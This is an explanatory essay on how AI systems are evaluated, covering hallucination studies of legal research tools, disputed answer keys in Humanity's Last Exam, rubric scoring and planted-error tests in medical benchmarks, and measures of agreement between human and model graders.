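The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that the study was criticized for comparing LexisNexis's general research tool with Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool limited to practical guides. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for general legal research. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times without getting it.

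The objection was fair, and once Thomson Reuters gave them access, the researchers ran their questions on the Westlaw tool in late May and published an updated version of their study. The Westlaw tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

Thomson Reuters then objected to the study's questions. Mike Dahn, who ran product management for Westlaw, suggested in a company post that the study had included types of questions the company rarely or never saw. He wrote that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements.

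Magesh and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They chose difficult questions to test whether the vendors had solved hallucination, and they don't claim to estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The 33% figure is therefore a poor guide to everyday work in a law firm. But Dahn's post doesn't include the company's questions or its definition of an accurate answer, so outsiders can't check the 90% figure. Incomplete answers can't explain the whole difference, because leaving them out raises the Westlaw tool's accuracy in the study only from 42% to 56%.

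LexisNexis objected to the definition. Its chief product officer told LawNext that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than the company did, and that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate. The company had also released a new version of the tool since the tests.

Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argues more broadly against classifying answers by whether they contain an error. Dahn distinguishes wrong references in a correct answer, wrong statements in an otherwise correct answer, and answers that are entirely wrong. Dahn considers wrong references to do little harm because a researcher who opens the cited case will notice them. Magesh and colleagues argue that such references may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

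Who is right depends mostly on whether lawyers read the cases they cite. Some people who file court documents clearly don't. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found over 1,000 filings with invented citations, an error that looking up the case would reveal. These filings make Dahn's assumption look optimistic for some users, though they don't show how carefully the average Westlaw customer checks. Dahn's three categories would still usefully add to the study's own, since a wrong reference and a wrong answer need different fixes.

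### A later test of legal research

The 2024 scores are now out of date. Vals AI's 2025 study of legal research is newer, but neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, so it can't show whether their tools have improved. The three specialist products it tested were Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage.

Vals AI also scored accuracy separately from sourcing, with accuracy making up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and suitability for sharing 10%. The law firms supplied the questions, reference answers, expected sources and other signs of a correct response.

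ChatGPT and the legal products both averaged 80% on accuracy when they gave a response. The legal products averaged 6 points higher on sources, but after weighting, that lead adds only 2.4 points to the overall score. The separate results are therefore more useful to a firm that cares mainly about citations.

The lawyers scored lowest overall, with 69% against 74% to 78% for the AI products, but they received fewer zeros and more partial credit. Vals AI thinks the lawyers' short, direct answers may have left out elements of the reference answers. If a client would have been satisfied with the shorter answers, some of the AI products' lead comes from how the law firms defined a complete answer.

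The products sometimes failed to find the documents they needed. ChatGPT would report the failure and then answer from its general knowledge, which could earn partial points. Magesh and colleagues' rules would count such an answer as incomplete if it was correct but had no citation.

Reference answers also contain mistakes, even when good law firms write them. Vals AI dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four AI products had noticed the error and answered for the right jurisdiction. A grader who stuck to the question as written might have marked them all down.

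### When the database is incomplete

Having lawyers check every citation is expensive, so researchers look for ways to automate the work. One method is to look up each cited law in a database and count the citation as false if the law isn't there. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested this method on four models' answers to 100 questions about Ukrainian law. The reference standard was a database of laws cited in Ukrainian court decisions.

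The first version of the database covered about 33,000 decisions, and 15% to 21% of the models' citations seemed to be false when checked against it. Ten weeks later, a new version covered 58 million decisions. The apparent error rate for the same citations fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%, and the models' ranking changed.

Ovcharov then searched a separate register of legislation for the 54 citations that the smaller database had flagged, and all 54 were real. The larger database flagged four citations. Two gave article numbers beyond the end of the legal code they cited, one was real but no court in the database had cited it, and Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may have referred to a repealed law.

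Ovcharov's original figure of 15% to 21% was believable partly because it resembled the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues had found. The resemblance was a coincidence, since Ovcharov counted citations missing from a database, while Magesh and colleagues counted answers that were false or badly sourced.

The larger database was a much better check on whether a law exists, but nearly all the models' citations passed, and with only 100 questions the differences between models were too small to mean much. The check also doesn't test whether the law supports the answer. Ovcharov could not rerun the original test because routine maintenance had overwritten the smaller database. Researchers who use a live database as their reference standard should keep a copy from the day of the test.

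Researchers can also plant errors themselves, so they know where each one is. Liu and colleagues put citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5 with search access found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same excerpts, about 41% of its warnings were right. Planted errors give a clear standard, but they may be easier or harder to find than the errors lawyers make.

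### The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 questions with short, checkable answers. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected the questions from experts around the world. A question could enter the benchmark only if leading models failed it. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Human reviewers helped cut these to the final set.

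FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in the official answers while testing its agents on the biology and chemistry questions. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, it then audited 321 text-only questions using both a literature-searching agent called Crow and independent experts. About 30% of the official answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research, about 50% were supported by it, and about 20% depended on interpretation.

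FutureHouse's own figure for the first group was 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points, as quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the benchmark. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

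The 29% isn't exactly an error rate, since a published paper can be wrong and the answer key right. An audit based on a literature search may also penalize answers that specialists know but nobody has written up clearly. Even simple facts can take work to settle. Forum users discussing the audit argued over a question about what snakeflies eat. One objected that no snakefly had been found in New Zealand, so there could be no record of them eating the species in question. Another cited an encyclopaedia which said that people had introduced snakeflies there but the insects hadn't become established.

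The makers did their own checks and revised their paper in September 2025. They found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers in a subset focused on biology, chemistry and health. When they counted every question on which even one expert dissented, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. Both 18% and 29% are high for an answer key, and much of the difference comes from how many experts must disagree before an answer counts as wrong.

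### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong answers

The filter for hard questions also raises the share of wrong keys, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key. Models solve 80% of the sound questions, and on 2% of the faulty ones they happen to give the same wrong answer as the key. The questions that survive are those on which the models' answers don't match the key:

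- sound questions: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.190 of all submissions
- questions with a wrong key: 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 of all submissions

The share of surviving questions with a wrong key is 0.049 / (0.190 + 0.049), or about 20%.

The problem grows as the filtering models improve, because better models remove more of the sound questions but almost none of the faulty ones. The next table keeps the other assumptions the same.

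| Sound questions that models solve | Surviving questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | about 20% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

The same arithmetic applies roughly to Humanity's Last Exam. If 18% of the 13,000 questions that got past the models had wrong answer keys, that would be 2,340 questions, or about 3% of the 70,000 attempts. This is only an illustration, because the 18% comes from one part of the final set and some of the disputed answers may be right. But a 3% error rate among contributors would be ordinary, and it could produce a benchmark with a serious problem.

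Wrong answer keys matter more as scores rise. If 18% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score about 82%. When Phan and colleagues published the benchmark, the best model scored 8%, so this ceiling made almost no difference to how the score should be interpreted. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. At that level, many of the answers marked wrong could be correct. A score well above 82% would suggest that the model had seen the key, since that is when it is most likely to reproduce the key's wrong answers.

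### Refining the benchmark

FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller, vetted set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The HLE team launched HLE-Rolling, which it planned to keep revising, and later HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis now includes HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original HLE among its legacy tests (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). Scores on HLE-Diamond and the original aren't directly comparable.

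The easiest way to clean a benchmark is to drop every question on which experts disagree. This removes wrong answer keys, but it also removes questions that are hard because the science is unsettled. A high score on the remaining questions shows that a model knows the settled answers. Measuring whether it can tell a user that a question has no settled answer requires a different test, with "experts disagree" in the answer key.

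## Writing a rubric and testing whether it detects errors

An answer key works well when the right answer is a single dose or date, but badly for open-ended questions. If a nurse asks a hospital's chatbot how to manage a patient's pain overnight, for example, the reply may run to several paragraphs, and two good replies can look quite different. A grader can instead use a rubric and mark each criterion as met or not met.

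### How a rubric produces a score

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about giving intravenous morphine to an older patient after surgery. A pharmacist writes four criteria, and a grader checks the chatbot's answer against them.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to check breathing and drowsiness before each dose | 10 | Yes |
| Asks about kidney function | 7 | Yes |
| Suggests a laxative | 5 | No |
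| Sets out the steps clearly | 3 | Yes |

The score is the number of points earned divided by the positive points available: 20 / 25 = 0.80.

Now suppose the answer recommends 200 mg of morphine instead of the correct 2 mg. The overdose could easily kill the patient, but no criterion mentions the dose, so the score is still 0.80.

The pharmacist could add a criterion with negative points, such as minus 8 for recommending a dangerous dose. The same answer would then score (20 − 8) / 25 = 0.48. Negative points don't change the denominator of 25, so a perfect answer still scores 1, but a bad enough answer can score below zero.

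Even 0.48 is a generous score for an answer that could kill someone. A safe answer that met only the 7-point and 5-point criteria would get the same score. If the dangerous answer had also suggested a laxative, it would have scored 0.68.

### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses this kind of scoring. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. The median conversation has 11 criteria, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but about 14% come from a list of 34 general criteria that recur across conversations. A language model, GPT-4.1, judges each criterion separately.

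HealthBench Professional followed in 2026, with 525 tasks based on real questions from clinicians. The tasks involve advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, or finding evidence. Physicians wrote the rubrics, which are much shorter than HealthBench's. In the samples that Farrow and colleagues tested, they averaged 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench.

Points let the writers of a rubric show which criteria matter most, and this can change the results a lot. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a study by Ismail and colleagues with five difficult clinical scenarios and 184 weighted criteria. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those that clinicians considered essential for safety. A plain count of criteria met would have hidden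 much of this gap.

Jiang and colleagues propose safety caps, which would limit the score of any answer with a serious failure. With a cap of 0.20, for example, the morphine answer would score 0.20 instead of 0.48. In a second paper, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo suggest recording safety-critical errors as a separate flag, but they have not yet tested that rubric. Caps and flags would both stop strengths from offsetting a dangerous error, but only if the grader notices the error.

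### Requiring a set level of coverage

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, take a different approach to offsetting. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with exactly 30 criteria. All criteria count equally and none carries negative points. An answer gets no credit unless it meets at least 10 of the 30, and its credit then rises in equal steps:

credit = (criteria met − 9) / 21

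| Criteria met, out of 30 | Plain share | Credit under the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 5% |
| 15 | 50% | 29% |
| 20 | 67% | 52% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

The threshold of 10 comes from physicians' own answers to 285 of the cases. Other physicians graded these answers, which met 10.19 criteria on average. The median was 9, so at least half of the answers would have earned no credit under the threshold. Perhaps the physicians wrote briefly and left out things they considered obvious. Zheng and colleagues call the threshold an anchor for coverage and say that it does not mark the point at which an answer becomes safe.

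Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models, which met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria. Under the threshold rule, the scores fell to between 17.8% and 32.9%. They take this gap as a sign that many answers collect scattered points without reaching the threshold, but the formula alone can produce a gap of this size. A model that met exactly 15 criteria in every case would score 50% without the threshold rule and 29% with it, even though all its answers passed.

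The paper's other results are better evidence of the problem. Of the 27,500 answers, 2,608 just missed the threshold, meeting eight or nine criteria, and about 80% of what these answers lacked was case-specific clinical content. Across all answers, models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the case-specific ones.

A coverage threshold makes it harder to score well by meeting a few easy criteria, but it doesn't protect against a dangerous statement. An answer that meets 20 of the 30 criteria and also recommends 200 mg of morphine would earn 52% if no criterion mentions the dose. If one does, the answer meets one fewer criterion, and its credit falls to 48%. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

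### Rubrics in law

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark from Scale AI with 500 legal tasks and 600 financial ones. People with law degrees wrote the legal tasks, based on questions that they or their clients would really ask, and then wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each.

The writers chose one of six levels for each criterion, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number of points within that level. One negative criterion, for example, deducted points for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. Each criterion had to be correct, cover only one thing, and contain everything a grader needed to judge it. Most readers also had to be able to agree on whether an answer met it. No two criteria could penalise the same mistake, and together the criteria had to cover every aspect of a perfect response.

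A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and software checked the criteria against the rules. Finally, another expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree". The experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. The median legal task has 17 criteria, so this leaves about one disputed criterion per task.

The final check is useful mainly for showing that the criteria in the rubric are sensible. It's much harder to notice what is missing from a list than to object to something on it, so the rule that a rubric must cover everything is the hardest to verify. The 93.9% is weak evidence that the writers met it.

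The best of 20 models scored 0.50 on the legal tasks with the HealthBench formula. To compare models on particular qualities, such as how they handle uncertainty, Akyürek and colleagues used a second formula, because some tasks have only negative criteria for a given quality and so no positive points to divide by. This formula places the score between the lowest and highest possible totals. For the morphine answer, those totals are −8 and 25:

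(12 + 8) / (25 + 8) = 0.61

The same answer with the same criteria therefore scores 0.48 under the first formula and 0.61 under the second. A blank answer would score 0 under the first and 0.24 under the second, since it makes no dangerous recommendation. Readers can't compare rubric scores from two studies without knowing which formula each used.

### Rubrics in science

Each research question in OpenAI's FrontierScience has a rubric worth 10 points. Wang and colleagues had each question's writer supply a worked solution and a list of items that a grader could judge objectively, such as whether the answer includes a particular equation. The items cover intermediate steps as well as the final result. At least two other experts reviewed each question and its rubric, and the question was dropped if the writer and a reviewer couldn't agree. A further expert review reduced over 200 research questions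 to a public set of 60.

Depending on how the rubric's writer allocated points, an answer with a wrong final result could reach the pass mark of seven, and one with a correct result could fail because it skips too many steps. Wang and colleagues call the method experimental and note that other researchers can use the same rubrics with a different pass mark.

*Apodex 1.1* (2026) reports results from a much stricter science benchmark of 97 tasks that involve analysing data and delivering files. A system fails a task if it misses any requirement. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the two best systems tested, passed 20.6% of the tasks. The morphine answer, with 80% of its points, would meet FrontierScience's pass mark but fail under this rule. All-or-nothing scoring prevents points earned on some requirements from offsetting failures on others, but a trivial omission fails a task just as a serious one does.

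Another benchmark, *FrontierPhysics* (2026), asks physicists to contribute their own research projects and write the criteria for them. General criteria also apply to every project. The contributors know the details better than anyone else, but they may find it hard to imagine mistakes they would never make themselves.

### Testing rubrics with planted errors

Farrow and colleagues tested whether medical rubrics detect errors. They took a good answer, changed one thing to make it wrong, and had the same grader score both versions against the same rubric. If the rubric detects the error, the original should score higher.

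OpenAI's o3 model wrote the original answers. Two other models had to agree on which of 13 types of error each answer could plausibly contain. Another model then inserted the error and left the rest of the answer unchanged. This model did not see the rubric, so it couldn't deliberately choose errors that the rubric would miss. Software checked the size of each edit, and a further model checked that the answer still read naturally and that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment. Failed edits were retried once.

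The main experiment used 1,921 pairs of answers from HealthBench and 1,723 from HealthBench Professional. Another 2,700 pairs came from LiveMedBench, a benchmark built from medical cases posted online.

Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) checked a sample of 117 HealthBench pairs. Each pair went to two reviewers, who judged whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They said yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews. In one pair, the original advised giving a child with an ear infection paracetamol or ibuprofen, and the altered version suggested aspirin. Both reviewers objected, and one explained that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness, in children.

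The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 69.2% of pairs. Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error: invented evidence, overconfidence, extra diagnoses and unnecessary urgency. Without those types, agreement rises to 84%. In one example, an altered answer credited a correct statistic about hair transplants to an invented study. A doctor thought this might persuade a patient to agree to surgery, while a physiotherapist thought it wouldn't change the patient's care.

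The sample contained nine pairs of each type, but some types were more common than others in the main experiment. Weighting the reviewers' verdicts by each type's frequency in the HealthBench pairs gives about 79%, so the uneven mix makes little difference.

### Ties and paired AUROC

The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie, which means that the planted error left the score unchanged.

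| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tied | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

The last column sums up each row in one number. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but the paired version is easy to calculate. Each pair in which the original scores higher counts as 1, each tie as a half, and each pair in which the altered answer scores higher as 0. With 30 wins, 60 ties and 10 losses in 100 pairs, it is:

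(30 + 60 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.60

A rubric that always favoured the original would score 1, and choosing at random would score about 0.5. HealthBench Professional scored 0.516, barely above chance.

Rubrics that behave very differently can have the same AUROC. HealthBench's rubrics usually give the original and the version with an error the same score, and when the scores differ, the original scores higher about three times out of four. A rubric that scored the original higher in 60 comparisons and lower in 40 would also have an AUROC of 0.60, but its score would nearly always change when an error was introduced, often in the wrong direction.

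Some of the original answers' wins are probably due to chance. When Farrow and colleagues regraded the HealthBench answers with the same model on another day, 13% of the pairs changed between win, tie and loss. If the altered answer scores higher by chance in 11% of pairs, the original probably does so about as often. That would leave roughly 20% of pairs in which the HealthBench rubric detected the error.

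### Which errors rubrics miss

The next table shows the HealthBench results by error type. The second column comes from the clinical reviewers, with 18 reviews per type. The last column gives the share of questions whose rubric had no question-specific criterion about the content that the error changed, as judged by a majority of three language models.

| Planted error | Reviews calling it consequential | Original scored higher | Tied | Paired AUROC | No relevant criterion |
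|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage (advises waiting when care is needed) | 100% | 73% | 24% | 0.85 | 24% |
| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% | 61% | 34% | 0.77 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication (a drug unsafe for this patient) | 94% | 57% | 39% | 0.76 | 47% |
| Over-triage (urges emergency care needlessly) | 72% | 47% | 42% | 0.68 | 47% |
| Omission of a critical step | 94% | 34% | 56% | 0.62 | 35% |
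| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 56% | 0.59 | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation from a limited group | 67% | 20% | 70% | 0.55 | 64% |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 100% | 20% | 69% | 0.54 | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 18% | 73% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Extra, unsupported diagnosis | 72% | 19% | 67% | 0.52 | 80% |
| Wrong threshold for acting | 100% | 16% | 72% | 0.52 | 88% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 19% | 66% | 0.52 | 95% |
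| Failure to seek information (only 6 pairs) | 56% | 0% | 67% | 0.34 | 33% |

The results for wrong doses and wrong thresholds are the most troubling. Every review judged these errors consequential, but the rubric gave both versions the same score about 70% of the time. It detected under-triage much more often, though reviewers considered that error just as serious.

Farrow and colleagues attribute the difference to what a physician can foresee when writing a rubric. If a question describes chest pain, the physician will probably include a criterion about emergency care. But few physicians would write a criterion for each of the dozen numbers an answer may contain, and an invented study is even harder to anticipate.

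HealthBench Professional's short rubrics cover even less, which probably explains part of its poor result. But adding criteria isn't enough. Within HealthBench, questions with more criteria had fewer ties but no better AUROC, because the extra criteria broke some ties in favor of the response with the planted error and others against it. Criteria unrelated to the planted error performed at chance.

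Even relevant criteria often failed to detect the error. For a dose error, a criterion counted as relevant if it referred to the drug, and an answer could presumably meet some of these criteria just by recommending the drug. For example, an answer could meet the criterion "Recommends paracetamol" with either the right dose or a fatal one.

### Specific and general criteria

The pharmacist could add either of two criteria to catch the morphine error. "Gives a starting dose of about 2 mg" would catch any badly wrong dose, even if the grader knew nothing about morphine, but it would miss an invented study or a wrong diagnosis. "Is medically accurate" covers all three kinds of error, but a grader would catch the wrong dose only by knowing the right one and thinking to check it.

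Farrow and colleagues compared the two approaches in an earlier experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical research questions. The general rubric had the same 12 criteria for every question, and the specific rubric had about 29 criteria tied to the facts of each question. With the general rubric, the results depended heavily on which model did the grading. The specific rubric reduced those differences and separated correct from false answers better. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria from the specific rubric, the AUROC on the hardest pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The conditions favoured the specific rubric, because the model that wrote its criteria had seen the text of the study behind each question.

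Results from HealthBench support using a rubric of specific criteria instead of asking a grader for an overall mark. Three grading models agreed with each other on 88% to 91% of decisions about question-specific criteria, but on 71% to 82% of those about general ones. A general criterion such as "is medically accurate" is close to unaided judgement and has the same weaknesses.

A rubric also shows why an answer lost points. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a single overall score merges correctness, completeness and relevance into one judgement, which gives developers little information about what to improve. A hospital that sees a chatbot repeatedly miss the criterion "asks about kidney function" knows what to fix, which it could hardly learn from a mark of six out of ten.

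Specific criteria still depend on careful grading. Qian and colleagues took answers that met every criterion in an expert's rubric and made small edits that broke one. Two models then had to identify the broken criterion and no others, and they succeeded for 27% and 34% of the answers. The test is strict, because a grader that judges each of ten criteria correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right for only about 35% of answers. But the rubric covered these errors, so the failures came from the grading, not from gaps in the rubric.

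General criteria remain useful for errors that a rubric's writer can't anticipate. In the planted-error study, they did about as well as relevant specific criteria at detecting bad treatments and needless urgency, but no better than chance at detecting wrong doses and thresholds. A sensible rubric would therefore have specific criteria for the important numbers and a few general ones for everything else.

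### Two remedies and their false alarms

Farrow and colleagues first tried adding all 13 types of error to the rubric as negative criteria, such as one for citing a fictional study. These criteria caught 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of the over-triage and 61.8% of the treatment errors. They caught only 30.8% of the wrong doses, 16.7% of the wrong thresholds and 2.2% of the omissions.

The result for invented evidence is weaker than it looks, because the grader also rejected real studies. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader called 29 of them fabricated, in one case on the grounds that 2026 was in the future. It also rejected eight of ten real studies from before 2024. The grader seems to have treated nearly any study it was shown as fabricated, so a chatbot that cited real studies would have lost points.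 About 45% of the original answers triggered another new criterion, for failing to ask for information.

The second remedy was to check facts online. A model split each answer into about 32 claims, searched for each one, and judged whether the results supported it. The researchers tried this on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. The checker extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and called it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It did well on wrong doses and invented evidence, which the rubrics had mostly missed.

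However, it also called the original text unsupported in 55.3% of pairs. Nobody verified the originals, so some of those warnings may have been right. If they were all false alarms and one answer in 20 contained a real error, only about 7% of the checker's warnings would be correct:

(0.05 × 0.78) / (0.05 × 0.78 + 0.95 × 0.553) = 0.07

A pharmacist who had to read 14 flagged answers to find one error would soon stop paying attention. Farrow and colleagues suggest that a more reliable source than a general web search, such as a collection of medical texts, might help, but they could not afford to test this.

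### What planted errors can't show

We can't infer from the study what share of a chatbot's own mistakes a rubric would miss. Real errors may cluster in answers that are poor in other ways and would score low on a rubric anyway. They might also be subtler than planted errors. The overall figures also depend on the mix of errors, and invented evidence, which is among the hardest types to detect, made up 23% of the HealthBench pairs.

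The AUROC also depends on the quality of the original answers. It rose from 0.61 to 0.66 when a much weaker medical model wrote them, partly because that model's answers were shorter. Changing the grader had only a modest effect. On the same answers, GPT-4.1 reached 0.61 and two newer grading models reached 0.62 and 0.66, and ties were the most common result for all three.

Because the two versions differ only in one error, a tie means that the rubric score didn't reflect that error. A score of 0.80 therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous dose, however carefully the physicians chose their criteria.

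### Improving a rubric before using it

Qian and colleagues found that telling a model to write criteria that separate good answers from bad ones improved the criteria only slightly. Choosing criteria by testing them on six sample answers of varying quality worked better, but about 18% of the chosen criteria were invalid for the task. Removing invalid criteria before testing the rest worked best, but it raised accuracy at picking the better of two answers only from 48.1% to 49.9%.

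They also found that different ways of weighting the criteria hardly changed which answer scored higher. Weights may still matter in medicine, because their test asked which of two answers was better overall, and a rubric could do well at that while giving too little weight to a rare but fatal mistake.

A hospital can check a rubric more directly, and cheaply, by planting errors. The computing for Farrow and colleagues' test of HealthBench Professional cost $99. A pharmacist could take 50 of the chatbot's good answers, change one dose in each, and have both versions graded. If the changed version scores lower in only ten pairs, the rubric needs more criteria about doses. The pharmacist should also have the unchanged answers graded twice, because some scores will move even when the text stays the same.

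## Grading the answers and stating the uncertainty of the score

Graders make mistakes when they apply the reference standard or rubric to answers. Even with perfect grading, the hospital's 83% would be an estimate based on one sample of questions.

### Choosing, instructing and blinding human graders

Graders should know the subject at the level the intended use requires. A ward pharmacist may judge routine dosing questions better than a professor of pharmacology, while questions about liver disease may need a specialist. Graders should also have no stake in the result, so the vendor's staff should not grade, and preferably neither should the study's authors.

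One grader is too few. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), two clinicians independently judged whether 50 chatbot answers were appropriately cautious when the user's message lacked important details. One clinician approved 52% of the answers and the other 70%.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026) describes a more thorough grading procedure. Ten physicians graded five models' short answers to 3,800 questions. All ten graded the answers to 200 of these questions, which showed how well they agreed. Two physicians graded the answers to each remaining question, and the tenth physician gave an opinion when they disagreed. The physicians had written guidelines with examples and rules for awkward cases. They worked independently and saw the questions in random order. If they lacked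 the expertise to judge an answer, they could abstain rather than record a guess that would be indistinguishable from a considered judgement in the data.

The study had no practice round, in which graders mark the same 20 or so answers and compare their reasons. This is an easy way to find unclear instructions, as long as those answers stay out of the results. Graders should stop conferring after the practice round, since deferring to a senior colleague produces agreement without adding information.

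Blinding means hiding from graders which system wrote an answer, what other graders thought of it, and what score any model grader gave it. Style can still reveal the author. In a study of German hospital documents, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) report that experts agreed strongly on which of two discharge summaries was human-written. Researchers can remove logos and standard disclaimers before grading. Afterwards, they can ask graders to guess who wrote each answer, and the blinding failed if most guesses are right.

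### Four measures of agreement

Suppose the hospital can't afford to have pharmacists grade all 1,000 answers, so it uses a language model as the grader. The model passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 840 answers are truly right, the results are:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 798 | 42 | 840 |
| Truly wrong | 32 | 128 | 160 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

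The grader misgraded 74 answers, but its score of 83% is only a point below the true 84% because the two kinds of error almost cancelled out. Anyone studying the 170 "failures" to improve the chatbot would find that a quarter of them were correct answers, and would miss the 32 wrong answers that passed.

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict, here 926 out of 1,000, or 92.6%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that passed every answer without reading it would give the correct verdict 84% of the time.

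Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If the grader handed out its 83% passes at random, it would agree with the truth on 0.84 × 0.83 + 0.16 × 0.17 = 0.724 of the answers. Kappa is the actual improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

(0.926 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724) = 0.73

A grader that passed everything would have a kappa of 0.

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The hospital's grader has an F1 of 0.96 on right answers and 0.78 on wrong ones, which gives a macro F1 of 0.87.

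The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits marks on a scale, such as one to five. It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between graders or from chance.

| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How much agreement would occur by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | That a low value may come from one verdict being very common |
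| Intraclass correlation | A consistently harsh grader, in versions that ignore leniency; how unreliable one grader is, in versions for averaged marks |
| Macro F1 | Whether the errors mostly raise or mostly lower the score |

The choice of agreement measure affects how reliable a model grader appears. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that reported how often model graders agreed with experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. On one dataset, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59.

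### How often physicians disagree

The data released with HealthBench include physicians' judgements on whether answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

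About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so it is reasonable to treat each case as one pair. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance on 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646 of cases. This gives a kappa of about 0.36:

(0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36

Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to one verdict being common. Its estimate of chance agreement is 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354, which gives an AC1 of 0.65 for the same data. On a widely used scale, 0.36 counts as "fair" agreement and 0.65 as "substantial". If a study reports only one of these statistics, the same graders can look mediocre or good depending on which one it reports.

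Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variation in the met-or-not-met labels among its sources. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%, the criterion for 15.8%, and 81.8% was residual.

The 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians pass answers, so a study with a single grader could easily report a score 7 points too high or too low.

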